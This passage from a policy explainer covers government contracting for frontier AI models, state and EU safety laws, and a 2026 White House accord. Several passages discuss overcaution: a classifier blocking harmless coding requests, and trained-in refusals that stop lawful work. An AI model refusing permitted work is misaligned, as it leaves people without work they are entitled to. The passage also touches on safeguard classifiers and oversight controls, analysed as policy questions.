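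According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had reported. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 then passed the blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic had already set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, so that dangerous ones would be less likely to get through.

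An agency that used Fable 5 to check its own software would have lost the model for more than two weeks, and the restored model would have refused different requests. Anthropic's choice was defensible for a product that anyone can buy, but an agency with a few hundred vetted users might reasonably want a different balance.

A vendor would probably do best to keep limits that depend on the customer's purpose in the contract, and to train in only the refusals it wants for every customer. This makes the limits on surveillance and weapons easier to override, but training them into the model would make it refuse lawful work unpredictably, which would give the government a better reason to buy elsewhere.

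### When a federal order conflicts with a safety framework

The largest AI developers also publish frameworks for dealing with the most serious dangers, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each lists the abilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections it will add if a model has them.

The frameworks mainly cover catastrophes, not how a government watches its citizens or chooses its weapons. An order to delete Anthropic's two disputed limits would therefore probably not have conflicted with its framework, but an order to remove a filter against hacking might well conflict with a vendor's framework.

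On its own, a safety framework is a company policy that the company can amend and a federal agency has no duty to respect. State legislatures have begun to attach legal duties to these frameworks. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

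#### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to put a filter against hacking on every model it releases, and a DPA order requires it to supply a model without that filter to the military's Cyber Command. The developer could not use SB 53 to refuse a valid order, because the Constitution makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. California's legislature also avoided much of the conflict by providing that SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and the developer, and by excluding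 lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 would still prohibit the developer from making materially false statements about whether it is following its framework, though it lets the company redact information to protect national security. Readers might therefore learn that a promise has an exception but not which customer it is for.

SB 53 matters more when the federal demand has no legal force. A developer that removed the filter because an official threatened it over the phone could not rely on federal law to override SB 53, because such a threat is not federal law. Read literally, SB 53's exception for federal contracts covers only a contract between an agency and the developer. If the agency buys the model through a reseller, the developer's contract is with the reseller, and California could argue that the exception does not apply.

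New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes duties similar to California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A developer facing a valid DPA order could make the same constitutional argument in New York, but California's exceptions may not all apply there.

#### Attempts to override state law

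Congress has not overridden these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state statute. In June 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a bipartisan draft bill that would suspend state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Nobody had formally introduced it by December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), and California lawmakers were already proposing more rules that might conflict with it.

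Senate negotiators have discussed a draft bill that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed it, federal officials would have express power over the release of a model, which the DPA does not clearly give them. But the power to block unsafe models is very different from the power to demand a model with fewer safeguards.

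#### The European Union

A conflict with the EU AI Act would be harder to resolve, because American law, including the DPA's liability shield, does not bind European regulators. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them for failing to do so.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It also does not normally apply to a model that nobody sells or uses in the EU. A separate version for the Pentagon would therefore cause few problems under the Act. An order covering every version of a model, including the one sold in the EU, could force a company to choose between disobeying the order, risking EU fines, and withdrawing from the EU market.

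### One contract, seen from both sides

Suppose the Coast Guard wants a model to summarize reports about smuggling and suggest which boats to inspect. It buys access from a cloud company, which has a license from the developer. The Coast Guard and the developer have no contract with each other, so each depends on what the cloud company has promised the other.

**Permitted uses.** The Coast Guard would like permission for any lawful use, so it doesn't have to renegotiate the contract whenever a mission changes. The developer would prefer a list of permitted uses. They could agree on a description of the work and two named exclusions, such as selecting targets for weapons and tracking Americans who aren't suspected of a crime. If the contract refers to the law and policies in force on the day they sign, later policy changes will not widen the permission.

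The developer still could not see a violation. It could ask the Coast Guard to check its own records each year and certify that it has kept to the terms, but this would help only if the Coast Guard checks honestly.

The Coast Guard would also want to avoid having to call a company for permission during an operation, which Emil Michael complained the Pentagon would have to do. The contract could let a named admiral approve an unlisted use in an emergency, provided the admiral reports it within three days. The developer might accept this for most work but not for weapons.

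**Changes to the model.** The Coast Guard needs the model to keep behaving as it did in testing. It could ask the developer to keep the tested version running for six months and give 30 days' notice before replacing it, with an exception for urgent security fixes. GSA's final clause requires a report when a change weakens a model's guardrails. A buyer also needs to know when the developer strengthens them, because new refusals can interrupt its work. A notice period would not have helped on June 12, because the Commerce Department's restrictions took effect immediately.

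**A separate government version** would let the developer loosen filters that get in the way of investigating smugglers without changing what the public receives. The legal risk is that once the developer has sold a version without a certain filter, it would struggle to argue in court that it does not supply one.

**Testing.** Before the model suggests any boats to inspect, the Coast Guard could run it on several hundred old cases with known inspection results. It should count refusals as well as bad suggestions, and repeat the test for each new version. The developer should provide a list of subjects the model tends to refuse. These tests may still miss rare problems.

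**Subcontractors.** The cloud company has to make its contract with the Coast Guard match its license from the developer. If it promises the Coast Guard any lawful use but has bought a narrower license, it will break one of the two agreements. The Coast Guard might also ask for a short direct agreement with the developer, because otherwise it could probably enforce the developer's promises only through the cloud company.

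A supply chain exclusion under section 4713 also reaches anything a contractor uses to perform the affected contract, as four trade associations explained to the D.C. Circuit in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). A cloud company that used an excluded model only to write code for the contract might therefore have to stop using it.

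**Disputes.** Under the government's standard commercial terms, a contractor must keep working while a dispute is pending. This binds the cloud company, but it binds the developer only if the license repeats it. The parties also have to decide whether a disputed use may continue in the meantime. If it must stop, the developer can block an operation by raising an objection, but if it may continue, the limit has little effect during the dispute. A reasonable compromise would let the Coast Guard continue any use that fits the agreed description but make it wait before starting one that the contract names as excluded.

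Either side could end the arrangement with six months' notice, during which the developer would keep supplying the tested version on the existing terms. The Coast Guard would use the time to test a replacement, then take its records and delete any copy of the model. The notice period protects the Coast Guard from a sudden loss of service. It also helps the developer, because the Coast Guard has less reason to compel a supplier it can replace.

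None of these terms could stop a valid DPA order, because Congress gave that power to the president and a contracting officer cannot waive it. The contract also could not prevent a designation, although a record of clear terms and successful tests would make one harder to justify.

The contract could still improve the developer's position if the government issued an order. It could record that the developer applies the same two exclusions to all its customers and does not retrain models to a customer's specifications. The developer would need facts like these to reject a rated order under the Commerce Department's rules. The contract could also state that complying with an order does not waive the developer's right to challenge it.

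The developer might ask the government for a written promise to cover injury claims, a promise the Agent Orange manufacturers never had. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, allows some agencies to make such promises for unusually hazardous work. The Coast Guard would probably refuse if the model only summarized reports, but the developer would have a much better case if the model controlled weapons.

### How vendors, contractors and investors have responded

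OpenAI contrasted its control over deployment with other developers' reliance on usage policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. According to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack" of technical, policy and human controls. He said that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

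That promise would protect trained-in restrictions better than anything Anthropic is known to have obtained. But the source is an account of a staff meeting, and OpenAI could enforce the promise only if its contract contains it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman later conceded OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal.

Anthropic kept its limits but cooperated more with the government in other ways. After the June restrictions, it promised designated agencies expanded early access to its most powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Other parts of the government were thus working with Anthropic to make its restrictions more effective while the Pentagon was excluding it for restricting military use.

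Contractors mostly complained about confusion. In their April brief, the trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that companies had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and had spent weeks working out what officials' social media posts meant. Some expected that they would need to rebuild products that contained Claude. The associations warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk.

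The associations were supporting Anthropic's case, and their warning does not show that companies left the market. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August technology companies were still proposing ideas to the White House to keep their federal contracts. The largest vendors evidently still wanted the business. Smaller companies may have decided differently, since they can less easily afford to remove a model from their products at short notice.

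The evidence on investors is thinner. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that by late September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A prospectus is written to persuade investors, so it doesn't show what they believe, but this one suggests that Anthropic did not expect losing Pentagon work to deter them.

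### The September 2026 order and accord

On September 29 President Trump signed two documents about advanced AI, and neither changes the government's power to alter a model. One is an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The president can tell agencies what words to use, but the order places no duty on AI companies.

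The other document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying the most capable models should have four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, especially on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that it does not hack into systems in unintended ways.
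2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

The accord rests only on the companies' consent. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

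The accord gives officials no right to approve a model, test it or change how it behaves. The companies would run the controls and work with their own auditors. The accord is also quite different from what Hegseth wanted, because it aims to stop models from doing dangerous things and does not mention a customer's permitted uses. It could still have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. A signatory that advertised these controls without having them would risk such action.

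The government has more influence through arrangements it made earlier in 2026. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a way for developers to give the government early access to certain models with advanced hacking abilities. According to The Washington Times (2026), the order describes this access as voluntary and forbids interpreting it as a licensing requirement. Just Security adds that the order cites no statute that could support mandatory approval.

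Some critics consider the system compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agrees, noting that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Their agreement is more notable because the two organizations usually differ politically. But outsiders cannot judge how much the system affects model design, because the White House kept the detailed framework secret after finishing it in August. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

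The June restrictions on Fable 5 are better evidence of official influence, because Anthropic changed its safeguards before the government lifted the restrictions. The Commerce Department relied on export control law, not the DPA. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two novel claims behind the department's letter: that an AI model is itself a controlled technology, and that giving someone remote access to it is an export. The department had previously advised that remote access to software was not an export. A customer sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the department's authority.

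Export control law lets the government restrict who receives a technology, which is nearly the opposite of making a company supply it. Officials could threaten export restrictions as leverage in a dispute about military use, much as they could threaten to fill a vendor's servers with rated orders. The known facts do not show that they did this in June, when they were worried that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak.

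The accord would not help an official who wanted a signatory to remove safeguards. The signatory also could not use it as a legal ground for refusing a DPA order, although the signatory's board committee and outside auditor ought to learn that one of the controls had been switched off.
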